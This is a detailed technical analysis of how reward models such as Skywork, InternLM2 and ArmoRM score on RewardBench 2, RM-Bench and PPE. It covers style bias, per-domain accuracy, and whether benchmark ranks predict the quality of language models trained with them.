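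A model's average score is a poor guide to what it is good at. In an extreme example from *VERA*, further training cut a 14-billion-parameter judge's Safety accuracy from 81.1 to 57.3 while its average rose from 67.1 to 67.4. The table below therefore gives the score for each domain. The scores for Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 and ArmoRM come from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, which took them from Ai2's leaderboard, and the others come from Malik and colleagues.

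| Reward model | Math | Safety | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Ai2's Llama 70B model | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
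| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Ai2's Llama 8B model | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.3 | 66.5 |

All four first-generation Skywork models score above 91 in Safety and Focus, the two domains closest to groups in the original benchmark. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 scores higher than it did on the old questions, with 96.9 in Safety against 93.0 before, and 91.7 in Focus against 89.9 in Chat Hard. It now has three wrong answers to beat instead of one, so the individual wrong answers in these domains must be easier for it to reject. In Safety, this may be because the correct answer is always a refusal.

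The model scores only 37.5 in Precise instruction following, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. If it scored as well there as in Factuality, its average would be more than six points higher. Nearly all reward models of that time were weak in this domain, and with 160 items the standard error is almost four points, so the scores barely separate the models in the table.

Ai2's own 70-billion-parameter model and Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 have nearly the same average, but they do well in different domains. The Skywork model is 8.5 points ahead in Safety and 5.2 ahead in Focus, but 4.6 behind in Factuality and 6.5 behind in Ties. It averages 85.3 to the Ai2 model's 81.6 on the three domains that continue older ones (Math, Safety and Focus), and 65.3 to 70.5 on the three new ones.

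At 8 billion parameters the pattern is the same but weaker. Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 leads Ai2's model 84.1 to 80.7 in the older domains but trails it 62.2 to 65.0 in the new ones. The small domains make the new-domain averages noisy, and only the Safety lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is well beyond chance. Still, the Skywork models' stable rank on RewardBench 2 seems to come partly from the domains most similar to the original RewardBench.

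Their results in the new domains are still respectable. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 beats ArmoRM, an earlier leader of the original benchmark, by 11 points in Factuality and more than 15 in Ties, neither of which the old benchmark tested in a comparable way.

### Where InternLM2-20B lost its points

Malik and colleagues list no model scoring below 72.5, and Liu and colleagues give only an overall score for InternLM2-20B, 56.3. Neither paper gives its domain scores, but some combinations can be ruled out.

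InternLM2-20B averages 19 points below Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2, or 114 points in total across the six domains. Precise instruction following can account for at most about 12 of these points, unless InternLM2-20B does worse than guessing there, so the other five domains must account for the remaining 102, or about 20 each on average. Failure in a single domain could not explain the gap. If InternLM2-20B had done no better than guessing in Safety and matched Skywork everywhere else, it would have lost only 72 points.

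InternLM2-20B's scores on the original RewardBench may help explain this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces them: 98.9 in Chat, 76.5 in Chat Hard, 89.9 in Safety and 95.8 in Reasoning. The Skywork model scores 13 points higher in Chat Hard, but the two are within about three points of each other in every other group. Chat therefore contributed a lot to InternLM2-20B's total of 90.2. Most Chat comparisons pair a strong model's answer with a much weaker one, and RewardBench 2 has no domain this easy.

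ArmoRM scored nearly the same as InternLM2-20B on the original RewardBench, with 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3. On RewardBench 2, it trails Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 by about 15 points each in Safety, Focus and Ties and by 11 in Factuality, but matches it in Math. If InternLM2-20B had followed the same pattern, it would have scored about 66. Half of its loss therefore probably came from Safety, Focus, Ties and Factuality, while the other ten points remain unexplained.

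InternLM2-20B does not seem unusually weak at ranking a correct answer above several wrong ones. RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, uses both pairs and longer lists of answers. For the helpfulness half, *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that InternLM2-20B scores 76.3 on pairs and 58.5 on lists, a drop of about 18 points. Skywork-Llama-8B drops about 15 points, from 78.1 to 62.7.

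The model may have been run incorrectly, as QRM-Gemma-2-27B may have been, but the evidence for this is weaker here. The three InternLM models' scores rise with size, from 39.0 to 53.4 to 56.3, as one would expect if they were working properly. However, a fault common to all three could produce the same order, and the scores come from Kunlun's table, with no second measurement to compare them with.

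### Choosing answers with a reward model

Malik and colleagues tested whether a higher rank on RewardBench 2 leads to better answers, starting with best-of-N selection. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that Ai2 had trained from Llama 3.1 8B to imitate example answers, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, programming, reasoning, general knowledge, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt, and the researchers graded the selected answers.

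The average score of the picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average on RewardBench 2. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. Its square is 0.76, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the picks' average scores.

Factuality was the best predictor of results in best-of-N selection on the seven tests. Math was a good predictor of results in mathematics and programming. Focus and Ties predicted less, perhaps because none of the tests requires quite the same skills. One of the Skywork models' strongest domains is therefore among the weaker predictors.

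The 0.87 correlation also depends on the set-up. The 113 models range from very bad to very good, which raises a correlation. Among the 17 reward models with individual results in the paper, the correlation falls to 0.66 when the three that Ai2 deliberately spoiled are left out. The researchers also chose a weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones were right so often that a reward model had little to choose between. A better reward model should therefore help less when choosing among answers from a strong chatbot.

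Ai2 trained two of the 17 models only on Skywork's first-generation preference data, starting from the Tulu model. These two score 66.7 and 65.6 on RewardBench 2, about six points more than most of the models trained from the same backbone on Ai2's own data. But they do worse in best-of-16 selection, scoring 50.0 and 49.2, while the models that score around 60 on RewardBench 2 get between 51.2 and 53.6.

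### Training a language model with it

The second test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same Tulu model with each of the 17 reward models, then measured the trained model's average score on nine tests. Before training, the average was 54.1.

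| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

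The RewardBench 2 scores of the nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points, but the language models trained with them score within 1.2 points of each other. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scores only 55.6 on RewardBench 2. Low scores on the benchmark identify reward models bad enough to harm training, but above about 50 points, higher scores did not lead to better trained models. DPO, a simpler method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 60.3 with the same preference data.

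The last row has the highest benchmark scores and the best picks, but nearly the smallest gains from PPO. A comparison of two Ai2 reward models traces this to the starting model. Ai2 trained both on the same combined data with the same settings, but started one from the Tulu model and the other from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both starting models descend from the same Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the training that turned it into an assistant. The Llama version scores 72.9 on RewardBench 2, against 67.9 for the Tulu version. But after PPO, the language model scores only 54.5 with the Llama version, against 60.4 with the Tulu version.

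Mismatched prompts also hurt results, though less. The two models trained only on Skywork data had the right backbone, but the prompts in that data differed from those used in PPO. These models finished one to four points below the first group. Malik and colleagues repeated some of the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty and found the same gap.

The experiment covers only one starting model and reward models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Ai2 did not run PPO with any of Kunlun's or InternLM's finished reward models. But the first-generation Skywork models have only Llama and Gemma backbones, so a developer using one of them to train another language model would face a mismatch at least as large as the one that lowered the score by six points here. Malik and colleagues advise such a developer to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model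 to their own backbone instead of downloading the model itself.

Nathan Lambert of Ai2 said in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that developers can use the benchmark to choose the best model for their domain when doing best-of-N selection or filtering training data, where the reward model doesn't have to share a backbone with the policy model. On that advice, a developer choosing between Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model and Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 would use Ai2's to select factual answers and Skywork's to screen for harmful ones.

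## RM-Bench: correct content against better presentation

Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 scores nineteen points higher than InternLM2-20B on RewardBench 2, but in Kunlun's measurements it scores 4.5 points lower on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench, a reward model compares only two answers at a time, but the wrong answer usually resembles the right one closely, and in a third of the comparisons it is also longer or better formatted.

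### Two answers in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues, the university team behind RM-Bench, used GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect answer in most cases. The original RewardBench often set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the stronger model's manner. The team's way of getting a wrong answer depended on the domain:

- Chat, 183 prompts. The researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to slip a factual error into a correct text, then had it do the same to its own correct answer. Annotators checked both versions and dropped any prompt where either one failed, which removed 336 of 519.
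- Code, 228 items, and Math, 529. GPT-4o answered each prompt several times. The team kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it.
- Safety, 441 prompts. For 284 harmful requests the correct answer is a refusal, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful one. The other 157 only sound dangerous. There the correct answer helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious.

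GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. The team had it strip the formatting to make a plain version, then condense that into a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one.

In Chat, correct answers average 423 tokens (word pieces) with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. In Code the averages are closer together, at 664, 628 and 503, so a preference for longer answers should have less effect on the scores.

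### One prompt through the grid

One Chat prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the short correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and a longer wrong answer 4.66. The other three scores below are invented to complete the example.

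| | Wrong, concise (4.47) | Wrong, detailed (4.66) | Wrong, Markdown (4.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (4.48) | normal: success | hard: failure | hard: failure |
| Correct, detailed (4.67) | easy: success | normal: success | hard: failure |
| Correct, Markdown (4.77) | easy: success | easy: success | normal: success |

Normal accuracy is measured on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy uses the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy uses the three cells above it, where the incorrect answer does. On this prompt, the model scores 100% on easy, 100% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 66.7%.

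The model adds 0.01 for correct physics and 0.19 for greater length, so a longer wrong answer outscores a shorter correct one. With a style bonus smaller than 0.01, it would get all nine comparisons right. A model that scored only style would get all of the easy comparisons right, none of the hard ones and about half of the normal ones, averaging 50%, the same as guessing.

RM-Bench averages the easy, normal and hard accuracies over the prompts in each domain, then over the four domains. The final score is the mean of these three accuracies, and its standard error is at most about 1.3 points.

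### From three accuracies to one rank

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Kunlun publish the three accuracies for eight of the 24 earlier models they compare:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 5 |
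| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 14 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 17 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 24 |

Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 scores 9.5 points higher than InternLM2-20B on easy comparisons, 2.3 points lower on normal ones and 20.7 points lower on hard ones, where the Skywork model is less accurate than random guessing.

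A preference for elaborate answers raises accuracy on easy comparisons and lowers it on hard ones, but the two effects do not cancel. A model with 72% accuracy on normal comparisons can gain at most 28 points on easy ones but lose up to 72 on hard ones. Skywork-Gemma gains 17.0 points and loses 29.8, which puts its average 4.3 points below its normal accuracy. InternLM2-20B gains 5.2 and loses 11.4, which puts its average 2.1 points below. Style accounts for about half of the 4.5-point gap between the two models' averages. The rest comes from their difference in normal accuracy, which is small enough to be due to chance.

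A reward model can strongly prefer style and still rank high. INF-ORM loses 4.6 points to this preference, more than Skywork-Gemma, but comes first because its normal accuracy is so high. Nemotron-70B and InternLM2-20B have almost the same average, although the accuracies that make it up are very different. The models ranked 2 to 11 of the 24 are within 2.5 points of each other, so their order is mostly noise. These scores come from an early generation of models. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, at 89.8.

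### Reducing the preference for style

Three experiments reduced a reward model's preference for style and measured the effect on its average RM-Bench score. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 27B on Kunlun's v0.2 preference data, then trained it again with the pairs reweighted to shift accuracy from easy to hard comparisons. They also cite SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting signals inside an already trained reward model. *RLBFF* (2025) compares an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one trained on the same data to judge answers against stated principles.

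| Change | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, weights from three overall targets | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, weights from separate targets per domain | −1.1 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| SteerRM on Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| Principles instead of Bradley-Terry, 8B | −2.7 | −0.2 | +7.1 | about +1 |

Large gains on hard comparisons raised the average by only about one or two points. Adding 2.1 points to Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 would lift it from seventeenth to thirteenth in Kunlun's list, still behind InternLM2-20B. That figure is optimistic because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights.

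### InternLM's advantage is in mathematics

The RM-Bench authors tested 36 models themselves, and InternLM2-20B does not overtake the Skywork model on their list. Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 is first, InternLM2-20B fifth and InternLM2-7B tenth. The list includes neither of the Skywork-Gemma models, so it offers no direct test of the reversal. It does break hard accuracy down by domain:

| Hard accuracy | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | All |
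|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 33.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 93.4 | 46.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 23.7 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 74.5 | 50.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | 20.0 | 67.0 | 22.8 | 70.6 | 45.1 |

InternLM2-20B resists the influence of presentation only in Math, where it scores 64.9 on easy, 68.2 on normal and 67.4 on hard. In Chat, it is more easily misled by presentation than the Skywork model is. Without Math, its hard accuracy would be 45.1 and Skywork's 52.7.

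Skywork's first place depends just as much on Safety, where it averages 95.7 over the three levels, compared with 86.5 for InternLM2-20B. The right and wrong answers in this domain differ entirely in content, so it is the weakest of the four domains for testing sensitivity to small errors. InternLM2-20B averages slightly higher over the other three domains, with 62.2 against Skywork's 61.5.

InternLM2-20B has the best hard accuracy of the earlier models in Kunlun's breakdown, but seven models on the RM-Bench paper's list have higher hard accuracy. The top two score 69.6 and 69.4 on hard but only 53.6 and 57.5 on easy, because they reward plain answers more highly. A high hard score can therefore come from a bias toward plain answers.

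### Why the two sets of scores differ

InternLM2-20B scores much higher on hard comparisons in Kunlun's results than in the RM-Bench paper, but 3.2 points lower on easy ones. OffsetBias also scores higher on hard comparisons in Kunlun's results, by 6.7 points, and lower on easy ones, by 0.7 points.

A change in scoring explains a small part of the difference between Kunlun's scores and those in the RM-Bench paper. According to Wang and colleagues, the official script pools all Safety prompts, so the 284 harmful requests count for more than the 157 harmless ones. The paper's scores are consistent with weighting the two groups equally. Pooling would raise InternLM2-20B's hard score by 1.5 points and its average by 0.8, but Kunlun reports an average 3.8 points higher than the paper's. For the eleven models that both teams list, pooling adds 0.1 to 0.8 points.

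A revised set of answers with weaker style differences could explain the rest, though neither paper describes one. Kunlun's breakdown also lists Nvidia's Nemotron-340B with exactly the same four figures as the RM-Bench paper. These were probably copied, so the breakdown may mix results from two versions of the test.

### Did the Skywork-Gemma models really fall?

For v0.2 the answer is probably yes. Wang and colleagues did not test Kunlun's released model, but they trained the same backbone, Gemma 2 27B, on the same data. Before any reweighting, their model scored 87.7 on easy, 71.2 on normal and 44.3 on hard, averaged over five training runs. Kunlun reports 88.9, 71.9 and 42.1 for its own model. The overall averages are nearly the same, at 67.7 for Wang and colleagues' model and 67.6 for Kunlun's.

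The evidence for v0.1 is less clear. Kunlun gives only its average, 68.5. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists 78.0 on easy, 69.2 on normal and 54.9 on hard, averaging 67.3. Those scores would make v0.1 much less sensitive to style than v0.2. The Skywork-Llama row in the same table exactly repeats the figures in the RM-Bench paper, so these Gemma figures may come from there too.

The table needs some caution because it prints the Gemma row's hard score as "549", and the paper's results for another benchmark, RMB, mistakenly repeat Skywork-Llama's RM-Bench scores. But the four domain scores in the Gemma row average 67.3, and so do the three difficulty levels if the hard score is 54.9.

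If 67.3 is on the authors' scale, v0.1 would tie for sixth when added to the eleven models that both teams list. Kunlun's score of 68.5 would put it tenth of those twelve. It may therefore have fallen to the middle of the field rather than near the bottom.

### The doubtful last place of Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2

Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 is last of the 24 because of its suspiciously low easy score of 70.5. It scores lower on easy than on normal, as do four of the 36 models in the authors' list. But those four score either higher on hard than on normal or less than two points lower, while Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 drops 24.9 points, which makes its easy score more suspect.

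Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the v0.2 data and got 86.2 on easy, 71.5 on normal and 46.6 on hard. Their five runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 on easy, so Kunlun's easy score is about 13 standard deviations lower. Kunlun's scores are 2.7 points higher on both normal and hard, whereas a badly loaded model would probably have done worse on all three levels. Kunlun's reported average of 64.7 matches its three printed scores, so any mistake happened before Kunlun calculated the average.

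Replacing only the easy score with 86.2 gives an average of 69.9 and joint twelfth place. Using all three scores from the retrained model gives 68.1 and seventeenth place. The earlier estimate, which used v0.1's easy score, put the model tenth. Its last place is not trustworthy, and it probably belongs between tenth and seventeenth. Only a new run of the released model could settle its rank.

### Old prompts with new answers

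RewardBench 2 changed both the prompts and the answers. RM-Bench changed mainly the answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues took their prompts from AlpacaEval for Chat, HumanEvalPack for Code, the MATH collection for Math, and XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and Ai2's own refusal prompts for Safety. The original RewardBench draws on the same collections. The team even started from 984 coding prompts and 447 mathematics prompts, exactly the numbers of coding and mathematics pairs in the original. (The paper does not explain how 447 prompts became 529 items.)

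When a model's score drops on RM-Bench, the likely cause is therefore the new wrong answers, which have smaller errors and controlled styles. Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the drop.

This suggests that the original RewardBench rewarded good presentation, and Kunlun's figures give this some support. Across the seven models in the breakdown other than Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2, original RewardBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.71 with easy accuracy on RM-Bench and −0.71 with hard accuracy. The four models that score highest on the original RewardBench also have the lowest hard accuracy.

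But seven models are too few to show a pattern, and the paper's figures point the other way. Among the eleven models that both teams list, scores on the original RewardBench have a rank correlation of −0.40 with easy accuracy and 0.80 with hard accuracy. Some of the weakest models on the original, such as RM-Mistral-7B, have the strongest preference for style. Presentation may help explain the order among a few leaders, but not the old ranking as a whole.

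### RM-Bench scores and trained language models

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on RM-Bench produce better language models. They used four reward models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the language model that Ai2 had trained with each one. Ai2 trained all four language models from the same 13-billion-parameter model, using the same settings for PPO, the reinforcement learning method it also used for RewardBench 2.

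The RM-Bench paper compares RM-Bench scores with results on two public tests in each of three areas: mathematics and reasoning, programming, and safety. It uses hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, and normal accuracy for programming, on the grounds that code answers vary little in style. The Pearson correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, which means that unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51.

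These p-values are consistent with twelve data points, one for each of four reward models in three areas. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, and the interval for 0.21 would cover most of the same values. The true uncertainty is larger because each reward model supplies three points, so they are not independent. The experiment is too small to show that RM-Bench predicts training results better than its predecessor.

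The team also found that language models trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in Chat relied less on style in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of open-ended chat. This is the more direct test of what RM-Bench measures, but it used the same four reward models. In a separate experiment, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores picked better answers in best-of-N selection on programming and mathematics problems.

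The four reward models in the PPO experiment average 52.2 to 60.1 on RM-Bench, well below both InternLM2-20B and Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found that, once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score no longer meant a better trained model. Nobody has shown that InternLM2-20B's 4.5-point lead would produce a better chatbot. Liu, Yao and colleagues warn that their correlation may not hold with other base models or training methods.

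## PPE and JudgeBench: human votes and checkable answers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained nine chatbots, each with a different reward model, and had the public vote on the results. Four of the reward models came from Kunlun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Neither Ai2 nor the RM-Bench team had trained a language model with a released Skywork or InternLM reward model. The Berkeley group used the votes to find out which measurements that take little compute predict a good chatbot, and published the measurements as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

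### Votes from Chatbot Arena

PPE Preference comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one or for a tie. It began with 50,000 of these comparisons among 20 leading chatbots and contains a sample of 16,038, taken after duplicates, personal data and harmful conversations were removed. About 55% of the prompts are in English, 1,823 are in Chinese, the second most common language, and the rest are in more than a hundred other languages.

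The main metric is accuracy, the share of votes, excluding ties, on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the voter preferred. Other metrics compare the 20 chatbots overall. Rank correlation measures how closely the voters' ranking of the chatbots matches the ranking that results when the reward model's scores decide every contest. Further metrics measure whether the reward model is overconfident about which chatbot is better.

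A reward model can rank very differently on these metrics. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 has the lowest accuracy of all the reward models, 56.6%, but its league table has the highest correlation with the voters' table, 0.95. Random errors in individual scores would have this effect, because they flip many close contests but mostly cancel out over the roughly 1,600 contests in which each chatbot appears.

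Voters also like long answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the votes, more than Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1, OffsetBias or Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B does. This helps explain why Starling-RM-34B is sixth on PPE Preference, though it was last on the original RewardBench among the 24 models Kunlun compared. When the shorter answer won the vote, Starling agrees with the voter only 39% of the time, compared with about 55% for the two Skywork models, 52% for InternLM2-20B and 46% for InternLM2-7B.

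The ranking also depends on the language of the prompt. On Chinese prompts, InternLM2-20B reaches 64.6% and InternLM2-7B 63.9%, against 57.2% for Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1. On English prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 leads with 62.9%, followed by InternLM2-7B with 61.0% and InternLM2-20B with 59.3%. The standard error on the Chinese prompts is about 1.5 points, so the gap on those prompts is well beyond chance. A likely cause is that the Shanghai laboratory trained the InternLM2 models on both English and Chinese preference data.

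### Thirty-two answers to one question

PPE Correctness uses programs instead of human voters to mark answers. Its questions come from five public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions with constraints that a program can check). Four chatbots, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, each answered up to 500 questions from each test, 32 times per question.

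The team generally dropped a question if the chatbot got it right in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its attempts. That left 2,555 sets of 32 answers, or 81,760 in all. Every set comes from a single chatbot, so a reward model can't find the right answer by recognising a better chatbot's writing. The wrong answers are also the chatbot's own mistakes, whereas many of those in RM-Bench's Chat domain contain errors that GPT-4o inserted on request.

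Frick and colleagues score the reward models in three ways:

- Accuracy. For each question they draw five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one scores higher.
- Area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, after rescaling the scores within each question to run from 0 to 1.
- Best-of-K. This is best-of-N selection with K answers, for every K from 1 to 32, and the team records how often the pick is correct.

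| Reward model | Accuracy | AUC | Best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 63 | 62.0 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 61 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 | 56 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

InternLM2-20B leads the Chinese models on all three. Its advantage is clearest when there are many answers to choose from. Among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B picks a correct one 56.5% of the time at the best value of K, the number of answers it chooses from, but only 46.2% of the time when it chooses from all 32. Skywork-Llama falls from 56.1% to 49.1%, and InternLM2-20B only from 58.6% to 57.0%. Having more answers raises the chance that one scores highly for the wrong reason, which developers call over-optimisation.

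The MBPP-Plus coding questions strongly affect the ranking. Always picking the longer answer is right only 31% of the time on these questions, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher does worse than guessing. InternLM2-7B scores 44%, while OffsetBias, whose developers trained it to resist such preferences, scores 74%. Without MBPP-Plus, InternLM2-7B has the second-best average accuracy of the reward models compared, behind Nexusflow's Athene-RM-70B.

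A reward model that can't solve a problem will struggle to judge answers to it. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PPE with generative reward models. With the correct solution in the prompt, all the models judged about 95% of pairs correctly. Without it, they misjudged between 15% and 35% of the problems they could solve, so being able to solve a problem is necessary but not enough to judge its answers reliably.

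### A check on Kunlun's PPE scores

Both PPE columns in the ranking of 24 models use Kunlun's measurements, but the Berkeley team also scored some of these models. On PPE Preference, the two sources differ by at most 0.3 points for ArmoRM, OffsetBias, Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 and the three InternLM models. On PPE Correctness, the Berkeley paper gives rounded scores for five of these six models, all within about a point of Kunlun's. InternLM2-20B's fifth place on PPE Correctness therefore has independent support, unlike its fifth places on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

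Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 is the exception. Liu and colleagues at Kunlun report 60.3 on PPE Preference and 60.1 on PPE Correctness, while the Berkeley team reports 56.6 and 56, about four points lower on each.

The Berkeley run is the more doubtful of the two. A technical fault that added noise to the scores would explain why the model had the worst accuracy but produced the best league table. Kunlun's JudgeBench score for the same model is also within 0.2 points of the benchmark's own figure. Only a new run could confirm a fault, but the possibility matters because the Berkeley team also used this model to train a chatbot.

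### Nine chatbots trained and put to a vote

All nine chatbots started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Frick and colleagues gathered 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from the Chatbot Arena pool and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and the starting model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers had each reward model score all 128,000 answers and built a separate training set from each model's scores. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the top-scoring one, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly picked rank, which was the same for every reward model.

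The team trained a copy of the starting model on each set with DPO, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Only the reward model differed between the nine runs. From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pairing, without knowing which model was which.

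The table gives each chatbot's Arena score, which comes from a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Given the dates, the Skywork models must have been v0.1. The RewardBench scores come from the leaderboard and Kunlun's list.

| Reward model used for training | Original RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | none found | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
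| Athene-RM-8B | none found | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 92.5 | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.2 | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

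Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The chatbots trained with InternLM2-7B, OffsetBias and the two Athene models are clearly better than the starting model. The bottom four, including those trained with InternLM2-20B and the two Skywork models, are indistinguishable from the starting model.

The differences are modest in practice. On the usual Arena scale, a model that leads by d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). InternLM2-7B's chatbot is 31 points ahead of InternLM2-20B's and would beat it about 54% of the time. The best of the nine scored 38 points above the starting model, which is about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B.

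The team recalculated the scores with a correction for length and Markdown formatting. The same five reward models stayed above the starting model and the same four stayed below it, so preferences for style don't explain the order.

Sharing a backbone with the chatbots didn't help in the Berkeley experiment either, although in Ai2's PPO runs, reward models built from a different starting model than the policy led to worse results. Skywork-Llama-8B comes from Llama 3.1 8B, as the chatbots do, but produced no improvement. InternLM2-7B, which has an unrelated backbone, did best of the four Chinese models.

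### Which scores predicted the votes

Accuracy on PPE Preference best predicted the Arena scores, and the paper highlights a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between them. Accuracy and AUC on PPE Correctness predicted the scores less well, and MATH was the most useful of its five tests. Rank correlations between model rankings had almost no predictive value. For example, Skywork-Gemma's chatbot scored 1173 despite its reward model's excellent ranking of models.

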